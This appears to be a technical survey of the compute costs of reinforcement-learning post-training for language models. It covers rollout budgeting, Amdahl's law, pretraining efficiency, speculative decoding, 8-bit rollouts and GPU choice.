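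When a run mixes tasks, the rollout GPUs also have to be divided among them. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 27 billion weights on several kinds of agent work at once, with eight rollouts per task and 256 per update. Every update needed a fixed quota of each kind, so they ran more rollouts of the slower kinds at the same time. In their first stage, code repair made up 43% of the tasks and used 50% of the rollout capacity, while office automation made up 34% of the tasks and used 17.5%. Task counts alone would have given a poor estimate of how much capacity each kind used.

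A developer can also check the balance during a run. In Miles, finished groups of rollouts wait in a queue until the trainer takes them. If the queue is always empty, generation is limiting progress and should get more GPUs. If it is always full, training is limiting progress, and the waiting rollouts go stale. Miles discards rollouts that exceed a set staleness limit, which wastes the GPU time used to generate them.

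### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one phase leaves the others as they were, which caps the gain. If generation takes a share g of the step and becomes s times faster, the whole step becomes faster by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-g) + \dfrac{g}{s}}$$

By Amdahl's law, if generation takes a share g of a step's time, speeding up generation alone can make the step at most 1/(1 − g) times faster. The limit is about 2 times for a generation share of 49%, 2.9 for 65%, 6.7 for 85% and 10 for 90%. The share is therefore worth measuring before choosing what to optimize.

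Chang and colleagues' results fit the law closely. Their method guesses upcoming tokens from earlier attempts at the same problem, so that the model can check several at once. With proximal policy optimization, it cut generation from 31.5 seconds to 15.2, a speedup of 2.07. The whole step fell from 47.5 seconds to 31.5, a speedup of 1.51, close to the 1.52 that the law predicts. Generation then took 48% of the step instead of 66%, so doubling its speed again would make the step only about 1.3 times faster. Under DAPO, where generation started at 54% of the step, speeding it up 1.4 times made the step 1.19 times faster.

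Phases that take up a small share of a step are rarely worth much effort to speed up. Gholipour and colleagues list a method that makes weight transfer about seven times faster. If transfer takes 5% of a step, that shortens the step by about 4%. Faster transfer could matter a lot more where the two groups of GPUs are in different data centres.

We can also use the law to check published claims. ROSE, one of the systems Gholipour and colleagues survey, reports 1.2–1.5 times faster rollouts and 1.3–3.3 times faster training overall. If nothing else has changed, a training step can't speed up by more than its most improved phase, so the two ranges can't share a baseline. Gholipour and colleagues confirm that they don't.

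An asynchronous run goes only as fast as its slower side. If that side is training, doubling the speed of generation doesn't shorten the run, and it saves compute only if the developer gives generation fewer GPUs. In a balanced job with 16 rollout GPUs and 8 training GPUs, generation that is twice as fast needs only 8 GPUs. The job then uses 16 GPUs instead of 24, a 1.5-fold saving, which matches Amdahl's law for a generation share of two thirds.

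These limits don't apply to methods that reduce the number of steps. If a run reaches the same quality in half as many steps, at the same cost per step, every cost in the breakdown falls by half.

### Common measuring errors

- Switching between time and compute. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SortedRL*, attribute up to 70% of "total training time" to rollouts in one place and 70% of the "computational resources" in another. In the 24-GPU example, the corresponding figures were 60% and 67% or 75%.

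- Letting warm-up into the average. The first step of RadixArk's run took 1,042 seconds, four times the median. Including it would add about 25 seconds to the average of the first 31 steps, so RadixArk left it out and reported the median.

- Adding up phase times that overlap. In an asynchronous run, the sum can be nearly twice the length of the step. It is safer to count the GPUs on each side and how long each side spends waiting.

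- Leaving out discarded work. Some episodes time out and some rollouts go stale before the trainer uses them. A ledger that counts only the rollouts in the update understates generation.

- Using policy updates as a stand-in for compute. The *Maco-RL* comparison between mixed and single-task training plots scores against the cumulative number of policy updates and labels the axis as compute budget. Rollouts for different tasks can differ greatly in cost, so equal numbers of updates don't guarantee equal bills.

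- Comparing unequal amounts of work. For the tool-using runs in *SRT*, dividing generation time by time per token implies about 405,000 tokens per step for the baseline and 280,000 for one of the rival methods. That rival finished generating slightly sooner, though it took a third longer per token.

- Mixing up peak speeds. Denain and Wu use a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 1,513 trillion for 8-bit ones. RadixArk's run trained in 16 bits and generated in 8, so its two utilizations would need different denominators.

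- Timing only the start of a run. Output lengths change as the policy learns. Zhang and colleagues note in *SortedRL* that better performance often comes with longer outputs, which would raise the generation share over time. The opposite can happen too. RadixArk reports a run in which a stronger model graded every token the policy wrote, and within five steps the average output fell from 14,070 tokens to 6,132 with no reliable change in accuracy. A ledger from the first step of that run would have overestimated the later rollouts by more than a factor of two, so it is worth timing a few steps again later on.

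## Which pretraining efficiency gains lower the cost of rollouts

The cost of an RL training step doesn't include pretraining, which is paid for before the policy generates its first rollout. For a given base model, the step costs the same whether pretraining took a week or three months. Pretraining progress can therefore make rollouts cheaper only by changing the resulting model.

### A test for any claimed gain

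Suppose a developer pretrains a model with N active weights on D tokens of text, then generates M rollouts that average L tokens each. Counting operations as before, the GPU time is proportional to

$$C_{\text{pre}} = \frac{6ND}{u_t}, \qquad C_{\text{roll}} = \frac{2N\,M\,L}{u_g}$$

where u_t and u_g are utilization in training and in generation. An improvement that shrinks D or raises u_t during pretraining saves money on pretraining alone. Raising u_g makes each generated token cheaper, and shrinking M or L means the experiment needs fewer tokens. N is in both formulas, and in the cost of the policy update too, so a model that reaches the same ability with fewer active weights is cheaper at every stage.

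To judge a claimed gain, then, ask which of these terms it changes. The table applies this to the main kinds.

| Change | Cost of pretraining | Cost of a generated token | Tokens the experiment needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better optimizer or schedule | Falls | Same | Usually the same |
| Better data, same model size | Falls, for a given quality | Same | May fall |
| Better data or design, used to cut active weights | Falls | Falls | Same |
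| Local attention, shared attention heads | Falls a little | Falls, most for long outputs | Same |
| Built-in draft heads | Rises a little | Falls | Same |
| Small model trained on extra text | Rises | Falls | Same, or more if the model ends up weaker |

Published evidence often covers only speed or only learning, even for methods designed for rollouts. Of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compare, 50 have a measured speedup but no figure for how well the policy learns, 17 have a learning gain but no running time, and only 12 have both.

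### Optimizers and schedules

An optimizer is the rule that turns computed errors into changes to the weights, and a schedule sets the size of those changes during the run. A better optimizer or schedule lets the model reach the same prediction error with less text, so D falls. The finished model has the same architecture and number of weights, so it decodes no faster.

The saving shrinks once the rest of the budget is included. If a developer uses half its compute for pretraining and half for reinforcement learning, and pretraining then needs only a third as much, total compute falls from 1 to 0.5/3 + 0.5 = 0.67, a 1.5-fold saving. Pretraining is now a quarter of that, so a second threefold improvement lowers the total to 0.56, a further saving of only 1.2-fold. By Amdahl's law, improvements to pretraining alone can't reduce the total by more than a factor of 2.

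If pretraining had been 90% of the budget, the first threefold improvement in pretraining efficiency would have cut the total cost by a factor of 2.5. A researcher who downloads an open base model and only does reinforcement learning saves nothing from that improvement.

Schedules can still affect results after pretraining. Developers usually shrink the weight changes over a run, often to a hundredth of their peak size. Microsoft AI stopped at a tenth for the base model behind MAI-Thinking-1 because its researchers found that this gave better results after reinforcement learning, though they don't report how much better. Someone who compared schedules only by prediction error at the end of pretraining could easily miss an effect like this.

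### Efficiency gains by operations and by time

Microsoft AI's report has an unusually clear definition of a pretraining gain. Its researchers fit a curve to the current design's results on their ladder of model sizes,

$$\text{Loss} = f(C) = A\,C^{-\alpha} + E$$

Here the loss is the prediction error on text the model hasn't seen, C is the cost of training, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α describe how quickly the rest goes away. They then train a candidate design at cost C′ and get some loss L′. The efficiency gain is the cost at which the old design would have reached the same loss, divided by the candidate's cost:

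$$\text{EG} = \frac{f^{-1}(L')}{C'}$$

A gain of 1.3 means that the old design would need 30% more compute. The answer depends on whether C counts operations or hours, as one of Microsoft's comparisons shows. Its model uses mixture-of-experts layers, which hold many alternative blocks of weights ("experts") and send each token to only a few of them, here 8 of 512. These layers alternate with dense ones, where every token uses all the weights. Microsoft compared this design with two versions of the more common one, which has experts in every layer, keeping the ratio of total to active weights similar.

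| Candidate | Gain by operations | Gain by training time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in every layer | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Experts in every layer, one of them shared by all tokens | 1.03 | 0.82 |

The second candidate is 3% better than Microsoft's design by operations, but Microsoft's design takes only 82% as long to reach the same loss. The results differ because operation counts don't reflect utilization. Training time is the number of operations divided by the speed the chips actually reach, so dividing the candidate's gain in time by its gain in operations gives its utilization relative to that of Microsoft's design. The ratio is 0.82/1.03, or about 0.80. The candidate's utilization was probably lower because twice as many layers had to pass tokens between GPUs.

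Microsoft AI compares designs by counting operations by default. Engineers have spent years tuning software for established designs, so any new design looks slow at first. Counting operations shows how two designs would compare if both had been tuned equally. This is a sensible way to choose a research direction, but it gives a poor estimate of next month's compute bill.

Neither figure covers generation, because even the time version measures training, where the GPUs process whole documents in parallel. A version for rollouts would compare the GPU time per generated token for two models with the same loss, at the batch size and output length of the planned run. Microsoft's own metric, the efficiency gain by operations, kept rising from 256 experts to 1,024, but its researchers chose 512 to balance quality against the efficiency of training and inference.

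### Fewer active weights for the same ability

Better data can reduce N, but only if the developer uses the gain to train a smaller model of the same quality, which makes each token cheaper. Microsoft AI reports that removing duplicated text improved both prediction error and later scores on reasoning benchmarks. A developer who uses such a gain to train a better model of the same size does not lower the cost of each token.

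Data improvements that help small models may also fail to help larger ones. Microsoft trained two models with 23 billion active weights on about 20 trillion tokens each, one on a science-heavy mixture and one on a code-heavy mixture. The science-heavy model started out ahead on held-out science text, as expected from small-scale tests, but the code-heavy model overtook it midway through training and finished ahead. The researchers suspect the cause was two repetitive sources that made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the code-heavy one.

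Changes to the design can also cut N, though the number of active weights is an imperfect guide to the cost of a token. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion weights, 12 billion of them active. It explains that when a mixture-of-experts model has to answer quickly, its speed is often limited by reading the experts' weights from memory. Rollouts are usually generated in bulk, where the main limit is sending tokens between the GPUs that hold different experts.

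Both costs depend on how many numbers represent each token when it reaches an expert. NVIDIA's model therefore compresses this representation from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 before sending it to the experts, which cuts the traffic per expert by a factor of four. NVIDIA used the saving to send each token to more experts, to improve accuracy at about the same running cost. A developer with a large rollout bill might prefer to use it to lower the cost per token. MAI-Thinking-1's base model uses the same idea with a compression factor of about two.

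### Changes to attention and built-in draft heads

Some design choices save little in pretraining but a lot in generation. Shrinking the KV cache is the clearest case, because pretraining doesn't need one. Each attention layer has several heads that look back over the text in parallel, and in the simplest design every head stores its own keys and values. In MAI-Thinking-1's base model, the 80 heads in each layer share 8 sets of keys and values. Five out of every six layers also use local attention, which looks back over only the last 512 tokens, so those layers can discard older keys and values.

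The report gives enough detail to calculate the saving. The model has 78 layers, and each stored head takes 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value. With 16-bit numbers, an attempt of 100,000 tokens needs the following memory:

| Design | Cache per token | Cache at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for all 80 heads, every layer looks back over everything | 3.2 MB | 319 GB |
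| 8 shared sets, every layer looks back over everything | 319 KB | 32 GB |
| 8 shared sets, five in six layers keep only 512 tokens | 53 KB, plus a fixed 0.14 GB | 5.5 GB |

Sharing helps by the same factor at any length. The saving from local attention grows with the length of the text, from a factor of 1.7 at 1,000 tokens to 5.8 at 100,000. Local attention also lowers the cost of training on long documents, but the smaller cache helps only during generation. It matters most in long episodes, where memory limits how many attempts fit in a batch.

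NVIDIA went further, sharing only 2 sets of keys and values among 32 heads. It also replaced most of the attention layers with Mamba blocks, which summarise earlier text in a state of fixed size. In its own tests, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and outputs of 64,000, NVIDIA reports that the model had up to 2.2 times the throughput of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and up to 7.5 times that of Qwen3.5-122B, with comparable accuracy on common benchmarks. NVIDIA ran Qwen with 16-bit weights and GPT-OSS with 4-bit weights, so number formats probably explain part of the gap with Qwen.

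NVIDIA and Cursor also trained draft heads, small extra layers that guess several tokens ahead so that the main model can check the guesses together. These add some work to training. Cursor added them only to serve Composer 2 faster, while NVIDIA reports that training them also improved the main model's predictions.

### Training a small model on more text than is cheapest

With a fixed pretraining budget, a developer can train a large model on less text or a small one on more. The split that gives the lowest prediction error is the compute-optimal point, often called the Chinchilla point after a DeepMind model. Microsoft AI runs most of its tests of new designs near this point, at 100 to 200 tokens per active weight, but trains its main models on 500 to 1,000. It trained MAI-Thinking-1's base model, which has 34.7 billion active weights, on 30 trillion tokens, or about 865 per active weight.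 Microsoft says it uses the higher ratio to get a more compact model for heavy inference use.

With the same number of operations, Microsoft could have trained a model with about 83 billion active weights on 12.5 trillion tokens, or 150 tokens per weight. That model would presumably have been somewhat better, but generating a token with it would take 2.4 times as many operations as with the model Microsoft trained, and so would training on a token in a policy update.

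A developer who wants the same quality from the smaller model has to spend more on pretraining. Let P be the pretraining bill for the larger model and R the bill for everything done with it afterwards. If a model m times smaller matches it after a fraction x of extra pretraining spending, the smaller one is cheaper overall when

$$x\,P < R\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

For example, if a model of half the size needs 50% more pretraining, it reduces total compute when R exceeds P, the compute used to pretrain the larger model. R includes rollouts, policy updates, evaluations and customer use, summed over every experiment that starts from the same base model. If Microsoft's reinforcement learning used about as many GPU-hours as pretraining, which is plausible but unconfirmed, a smaller model with this tradeoff would use roughly as much total compute as the larger one, before counting customer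 use.

According to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), the usual recipes for dividing a pretraining budget assume that a model is trained once and queried once. Earlier work accounted for the number of later queries, but assumed one attempt at each. The 2026 paper also accounts for the gains from repeated attempts. If a checker can pick out a correct answer, a small model that succeeds 30% of the time gets a question right 51% of the time with two attempts. For the same money, a model that costs twice as much per attempt gets only one attempt, so it does worse if it succeeds 40% of the time.

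Reinforcement learning also relies on repeated attempts, but a smaller model can lose its cost advantage if it fails too often. The cost of a successful rollout is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If halving the model's size halves the cost of an attempt but cuts the success rate on hard tasks from 50% to 20%, each success costs 25% more, and groups of attempts that all fail become more common.

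People who start from an open model don't pay for the extra pretraining, so they can choose a base that generates cheaply. Inference performance was one of Cursor's criteria when it chose a base for Composer 2. It picked Kimi K2.5, which has just over a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token.

### Whether a better base model needs less reinforcement learning

Cursor's experiment on continued pretraining is the most direct evidence here. The versions that predicted text better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards when each went through the same reinforcement learning run for a fixed number of steps.

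A run would be cheaper if it reached a given reward in fewer steps, but Cursor doesn't report the number of steps to a common target or the length of the rollouts. The evidence is also limited to three data points on one small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B.

Still, a slightly better base model could save many reinforcement learning steps. Microsoft AI describes progress in its reinforcement learning runs as log-linear, which suggests that each doubling of the number of steps adds about the same amount to the score. If each doubling adds 3 points, a base model that starts 3 points higher and improves at the same rate reaches any given score in half the steps. This also halves the cost of rollouts, provided they don't get longer. A pretraining improvement could therefore reduce M, the number of rollouts, without changing the cost per token.

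Continued pretraining on existing text also takes a third as much GPU time per token as generating text and training on it, assuming the earlier example's utilization of 5% in generation and 30% in training. But a developer can't freely substitute one for the other. Prediction error falls more slowly as training goes on, and Cursor still needed a large amount of reinforcement learning to get a useful agent.

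Microsoft similarly trained its model on another 3.4 trillion tokens after the main pretraining run, with more maths, science and code, partly to prepare it for reinforcement learning. Its report has no experiment that isolates how this stage affected the cost of reinforcement learning.

### What published rates of algorithmic progress measure

Estimates of algorithmic progress are often the basis for claims that AI experiments are getting cheaper. Most of them measure how quickly the training compute for a fixed level of ability falls. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then modelled ability as

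$$\text{ability} = k \ln F + b$$

where F is the number of operations in training, k is how much ability grows with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's LLaMA families, where the recipe stayed the same, and got 0.168 on average. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

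The plausible range is wide, from 1 to 50, mostly because k is very uncertain. If compute contributes less to ability, algorithms must account for more of the observed progress in the model. LLaMA 3.1 alone implies a rate of about 20.

In principle, F covers the whole final training run, so it should include rollouts, but developers publish little about their post-training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) concludes that, for this reason, existing estimates don't fully capture post-training gains. F also leaves out experiments, and counting operations understates the GPU time that decoding takes. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models trained on a larger model's outputs, because the smaller model's total doesn't include the compute used to generate those outputs, but they couldn't tell how much synthetic data had gone into training the remaining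 models.

| Estimate | Compute falls each year by | What it measures | Are rollouts included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI study from 2024 | 3× | Pretraining | No |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× (1–50×) | Final training run | Partly, and mostly missing from the data |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10× (2–50×) | All training, as a best guess | Yes, by judgement |
| MIRI | 16–60× | Final training run, for models catching up with earlier ones | Partly |
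| Tadepalli | 2.5× (1.5–7.5×) | Mainly running a model at a fixed score | Generation is, the number of rollouts is not |

The high figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared. Those models need less training compute to reach a given score, but they write far longer answers. A rate based on training compute includes that saving but not the increase in L, the length of each rollout.

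According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The first was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the Transformer design that current language models use. The second was the Chinchilla rebalancing, which favoured smaller models trained on more text. The two changes affect rollouts differently. The Transformer made training much more efficient, but its KV cache grows with every token, whereas an LSTM's memory has a fixed size. The Chinchilla rebalancing also makes tokens cheaper to generate, because the models are smaller.

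Both gains grow with scale, so a small experiment benefits less than a frontier run. In the same work, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. The 88% figure is suggestive at best, because it relies on extending such curves to about 10²³ operations, five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments.

Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress matters most for small models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 88% of the performance of the top models to more training compute, up from 77% earlier. Shared algorithmic progress and company-specific techniques explain much more of the performance of models that reach a given score with the fewest training operations. Models that take fewer operations to train also tend to have fewer active weights, but not always.

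Estimates of inference efficiency are more relevant to a rollout budget than estimates of training efficiency. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes the two because he wants to know how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. His main source estimates that the compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has fallen by a factor of about 3.2 a year, excluding hardware improvements. That estimate relies on prices for a small set of open models over a short period, so he pools it with three estimates of training efficiency and gets a factor of 2.5 a year.

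*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three rates between 3 and 4 times a year. One is for training compute, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and one comes from model prices. Their similarity doesn't show that the same improvements caused them. With a fixed number of tokens per weight, pretraining operations grow with the square of the number of weights. A sixfold saving in pretraining then shrinks the model by √6, so each token takes about 2.4 times fewer operations. If the whole saving came from needing less text, the operations per token wouldn't change, and if it all came from a smaller model trained on the same text, they would fall sixfold. Tadepalli's 2.5 is close to 2.4, but with error bars this wide that may well be a coincidence.

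## Making each generated token cheaper

After choosing a base model, a developer can also make rollouts cheaper by spending less GPU time on each token. Most methods for this come from companies that serve chatbots, and training software borrows them along with the serving programs vLLM and SGLang. The methods need adapting for training because the weights keep changing and the update needs the correct probability for every token. Gholipour and colleagues point out that training also has an advantage over serving, because its prompts are known in advance and recur many times during a run.

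### Batching and prefix reuse

A chatbot service limits its batch size because larger batches slow down each user's text. A trainer has no users waiting, so it can add attempts to the batch until their KV caches fill the memory. Larger batches lower the cost of each token, but they also use up the idle arithmetic capacity that some methods below depend on.

Prefix reuse saves work when several requests begin with the same text. The GPU prefills that text once, and every request reads the stored keys and values. In GRPO training, all the attempts in a group answer the same prompt, so they always share a prefix.

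Reusing the prompt's cache saves more when the prompt is long relative to the answers. If 16 attempts share a 300-token maths problem and each writes 8,000 tokens, reuse cuts the tokens processed from 132,800 to 128,300, about 3%. If the prompt is instead 20,000 tokens of source code and each answer is 500 tokens, the total falls from 328,000 to 28,000. The proportional saving in time is smaller, because a prefilled token takes less GPU time than a decoded one. The group also stores one copy of the prompt's cache instead of 16, which leaves room for more attempts. Reuse matters even more in episodes, where each turn adds to the history.

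A stored prefix is valid only until the next weight update. Recomputing it can take a lot of compute in asynchronous systems that load new weights while attempts are still running. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *History Doesn't Repeat Itself but Rollouts Rhyme* that such a system has to recompute the cache for everything the unfinished attempts have written. If 128 attempts are each 5,000 tokens long when the weights change, the GPUs must prefill 640,000 tokens to resume them all.

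### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic units that sit idle during ordinary decoding. A drafter, which takes little compute to run, predicts the next few tokens, and the policy processes them all in a single pass, as it would a prompt. This pass gives the policy's own probabilities at every predicted position.

The sampling program then goes through the positions in order, drawing a token from the policy's probabilities at each one. When a draw differs from the guess, the program stops, keeps the drawn token and discards the remaining guesses. Every token in the finished text is therefore drawn from the policy, given the text before it. The guesses affect only how many tokens each pass produces.

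A second procedure accepts more guesses when the drafter has probabilities of its own. Let the drafter propose token x with probability q(x), and let p(x) be the policy's probability. The program accepts the guess with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection, it draws a replacement in proportion to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The overall probability of ending up with x is

$$\min(p(x),q(x)) + \Big(1-\sum_y \min(p(y),q(y))\Big)\,\frac{\max(0,\,p(x)-q(x))}{\sum_y \max(0,\,p(y)-q(y))} = p(x)$$

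The equation holds because the bracket and the denominator are equal. For example, if the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the drafter gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the program accepts 80% of guesses. Accepted guesses contribute 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three tokens' final probabilities. The other 20% of the time, the program picks the second or third token with equal chance, which adds 0.1 to each and restores the policy's probabilities. The simpler matching procedure would accept only 43% of this drafter's guesses.

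This exactness matters in training because the update treats every rollout as a sample from the policy. The update must also use the policy's probabilities, not the drafter's.

In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested the method at NVIDIA on 32 GB200 GPUs. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems, starting once from the base model and once from the version already trained to reason. Their drafter was EAGLE-3, a small network they first trained on the policy's own answers to the training prompts. The table gives the average seconds per step.

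| Stage | Base model, ordinary | Base model, speculative | Reasoning model, ordinary | Reasoning model, speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and weight transfer | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Generation | 100.0 | 56.6 | 133.6 | 87.0 |
| Recomputing token probabilities | 17.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 18.1 |
| Policy update | 31.3 | 30.5 | 31.4 | 30.5 |
| Whole step | 151.2 | 107.5 | 185.3 | 137.4 |

Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from about 3% to 33% for the base model and from about 60% to 70% for the reasoning model. The curves with and without speculation overlapped closely in both cases. The step times don't include training the drafter beforehand.

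On its research site, NVIDIA summarises the work in *Accelerating RL Post-Training with Speculative Decoding in NeMo RL* as rollouts up to 1.8 times faster and steps up to 1.4 times faster. Solving Amdahl's law for the generation share gives

$$g = \frac{1-1/S}{1-1/s} = \frac{1-1/1.4}{1-1/1.8} \approx 64\%$$

Generation took 66% of the base model's measured step time (100.0/151.2), which is consistent with the two headline figures. Because those figures are rounded, they would fit any share from about 56% to 72%, so the full timings are a better check. With a 66% share and generation 1.77 times faster, Amdahl's law predicts a step 1.40 times faster, and the measured figure is 1.41.

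A pass with three guesses yielded 3.32 tokens on average for the base model, but generation sped up by only 1.77. Each pass must therefore have taken about 1.9 times as long as an ordinary decoding step. The same division shows why longer guesses did worse:

| Tokens guessed | Base: tokens per pass | Base: generation speedup | Base: relative time per pass | Reasoning: tokens per pass | Reasoning: generation speedup | Reasoning: relative time per pass |
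|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.32 | 1.77 | 1.9 | 2.77 | 1.53 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 4.35 | 1.44 | 3.0 | 3.23 | 0.84 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 5.06 | 1.21 | 4.2 | 3.48 | 0.71 | 4.9 |

With five or more guesses, the reasoning model generated more slowly than without speculation. The number of accepted tokens still rose, so a developer who monitored only that number might conclude that performance was improving. Iso and colleagues also tried n-gram drafting, which looks for repeated phrases instead of running a network. It averaged more than two tokens per pass, yet generation took 1.4 times as long for the base model and twice as long for the reasoning model.

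The speedup also depends on the drafter's training data. When Iso and colleagues trained the drafter on general chat instead of maths answers, the speedup fell from 1.77 to 1.51 for the base model and from 1.53 to 1.19 for the reasoning model. Continuing to train the drafter during the run raised the lower speedups to 1.63 and 1.26, but made almost no difference when the drafter had first been trained on maths answers.

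Speculation helps less in asynchronous training, because much of the generation already overlaps with other work. In a test on 16 nodes, it cut the time trainers spent waiting for rollouts from 10.4 seconds per step to 0.6, and the step time from 75.0 seconds to 60.5. The step shortened by more than the waiting did, so something else must have changed between the two runs. The NVIDIA summary gives a gain of only about 10% for this case, so the 1.24-fold speedup implied by the step times looks optimistic. The summary's projected gain of about 2.5 times for a model with 235 billion weights comes from a simulator. Iso and colleagues call such results "opportunity envelopes", meaning roughly the best one could hope for.

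### Drafting from earlier rollouts

A drafter doesn't have to be a network. Training runs usually make several full passes, called epochs, through their prompts. The update rule keeps the policy from changing much at once, so its answers to a problem are very similar from one epoch to the next.

He et al. measured how closely answers resembled the previous epoch's answers to the same prompt, using five maths and code datasets and models with 14 billion weights. At each point in an answer, they searched the previous epoch's answers for the three most recent tokens and counted how many of the tokens that followed matched. On average, they could have copied 93% of the tokens in maths answers and 75% in code. The overlap grew during training.

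A live system would save less than these percentages suggest. They come from comparing finished answers, whereas a live drafter's guess length has to be set before the end of the match is known. Most matches were one or two tokens long, though the long ones contained most of the text.

Their system, RhymeRL, stores the previous answers to each prompt in a suffix tree, an index that finds any earlier phrase quickly. Where earlier answers diverge after the same phrase, it follows the branch whose answers earned more reward, since training makes such answers more likely. It starts by guessing two tokens at a time and lengthens the guess by two whenever the policy accepts every token, up to 32. After any rejection, it goes back to two. RhymeRL keeps the trees in ordinary memory and runs them on CPU cores that are mostly idle. For a dataset of 230,000 prompts on eight machines, the trees took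 less than 80 gigabytes per machine.

RhymeRL also switches speculation off when the batch grows too large for the current acceptance rate. At that size, ordinary decoding already keeps the arithmetic units busy, and checking wrong guesses takes time from useful work. He et al. report speedups of up to 2.6 times with no loss of accuracy, but part of that gain comes from a new way of scheduling rollouts, not from drafting.

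SRT, Chang and colleagues' method from the earlier Amdahl's law examples, drafts from past attempts in much the same way, but it also adds tokens to its tree while an attempt is still running, so the other attempts in the group can use them immediately. This helps somewhat in the first epoch, when there are no older answers to copy. Time per token fell by a factor of 2.2 under proximal policy optimization, 2.0 under GRPO, 1.4 under DAPO and 1.9 under ReTool. The smaller gain under DAPO, which probably had the fullest batches, fits what He and colleagues say about batch size. SRT can also use idle GPUs to generate drafts for upcoming prompts, but the only evidence for that feature is a simulation.

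Chang and colleagues measured speed and accepted tokens on a model with only 1.5 billion weights, and did not test final accuracy. The sampling procedure guarantees that the rollouts follow the policy, so accuracy is a smaller worry than whether the speedup holds for larger models. Neither system helps much if a run uses each prompt only once.

### Rollouts in 8-bit numbers

Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory the GPU reads for each token, and many GPUs do 8-bit arithmetic faster. A service provider can convert a model once and check its quality before release, but reinforcement learning requires converting the weights after every update. The converted model also gives slightly different probabilities from the one being trained.

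*FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at NVIDIA for training. It divides each weight matrix into blocks of 128 by 128, each with its own scale, so one large weight makes the rounding coarser only within its own block. It keeps a few sensitive parts in 16 bits, including the final layer that produces the token probabilities. To store the KV cache in 8 bits as well, the software has to measure suitable scales again at each step, because the range of the keys and values changes as the weights change.

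With 8-bit weights, Qwen3-8B generated about 10–20% faster on eight H100-class GPUs, with the larger gains on long outputs. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, generated about 30–50% faster on 16 of these GPUs, although the paper's summary gives a maximum of 44%. Qiu and colleagues attribute the larger model's greater speedup partly to memory. Halving a large model's memory use leaves much more room for KV caches, so the GPU can run more attempts at once. They didn't separate this effect from their other explanations, such as the larger model's heavier arithmetic.

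For the 8-billion-parameter model, validation accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed close to the 16-bit run's when the trainer multiplied each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of its 16-bit to its 8-bit probability, capped at 2. Without this correction, accuracy dropped noticeably. The larger model's accuracy also matched its 16-bit run's, but both runs used the correction, because mixture-of-experts models have a mismatch problem even in 16 bits.

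Speculative decoding can be combined with 8-bit rollouts, but it then preserves the 8-bit policy's distribution, so the trainer still has to correct for rounding. Gholipour and colleagues expect that lower precision would also make the policy reject more draft tokens, though none of the work they survey has measured this.

### Matching the GPU to the task

Prefill needs fast arithmetic and decoding needs fast memory, and GPUs differ in how much of each they provide for the money. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six Nvidia H20s with two H800s for rollouts. The two sets cost about the same on the paper's price index.

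| | One H20 | One H800 | Six H20s | Two H800s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 148 | 989.5 | 888 | 1,979 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 4 | 3.35 | 24 | 6.7 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 576 | 160 |
| Relative price | 1.00 | 2.85 | 6.00 | 5.70 |

For roughly the same money, the H800s provide 2.2 times the arithmetic throughput and the H20s provide 3.6 times the memory bandwidth. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B on two tasks with prefix reuse enabled. FrozenLake is a grid game with 20 to 100 turns per episode, so the model keeps reading new observations and spends most of its time in prefill. GEM-Math has fewer than five turns with long reasoning in each, so the model spends most of its time decoding.

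On FrozenLake, the H800s took 0.53 to 0.98 times as long as the H20s, depending on batch size. On GEM-Math, the H20s took 0.49 to 0.79 times as long as the H800s. A developer who used one chip for all rollouts could therefore pay about twice as much as necessary on some tasks. The number of turns is a reasonable first guide to choosing a chip, since the tasks in the researchers' production clusters had either fewer than five turns or more than ten. A short test at the planned batch size is still worthwhile, because the FrozenLake difference almost vanished at one batch size.

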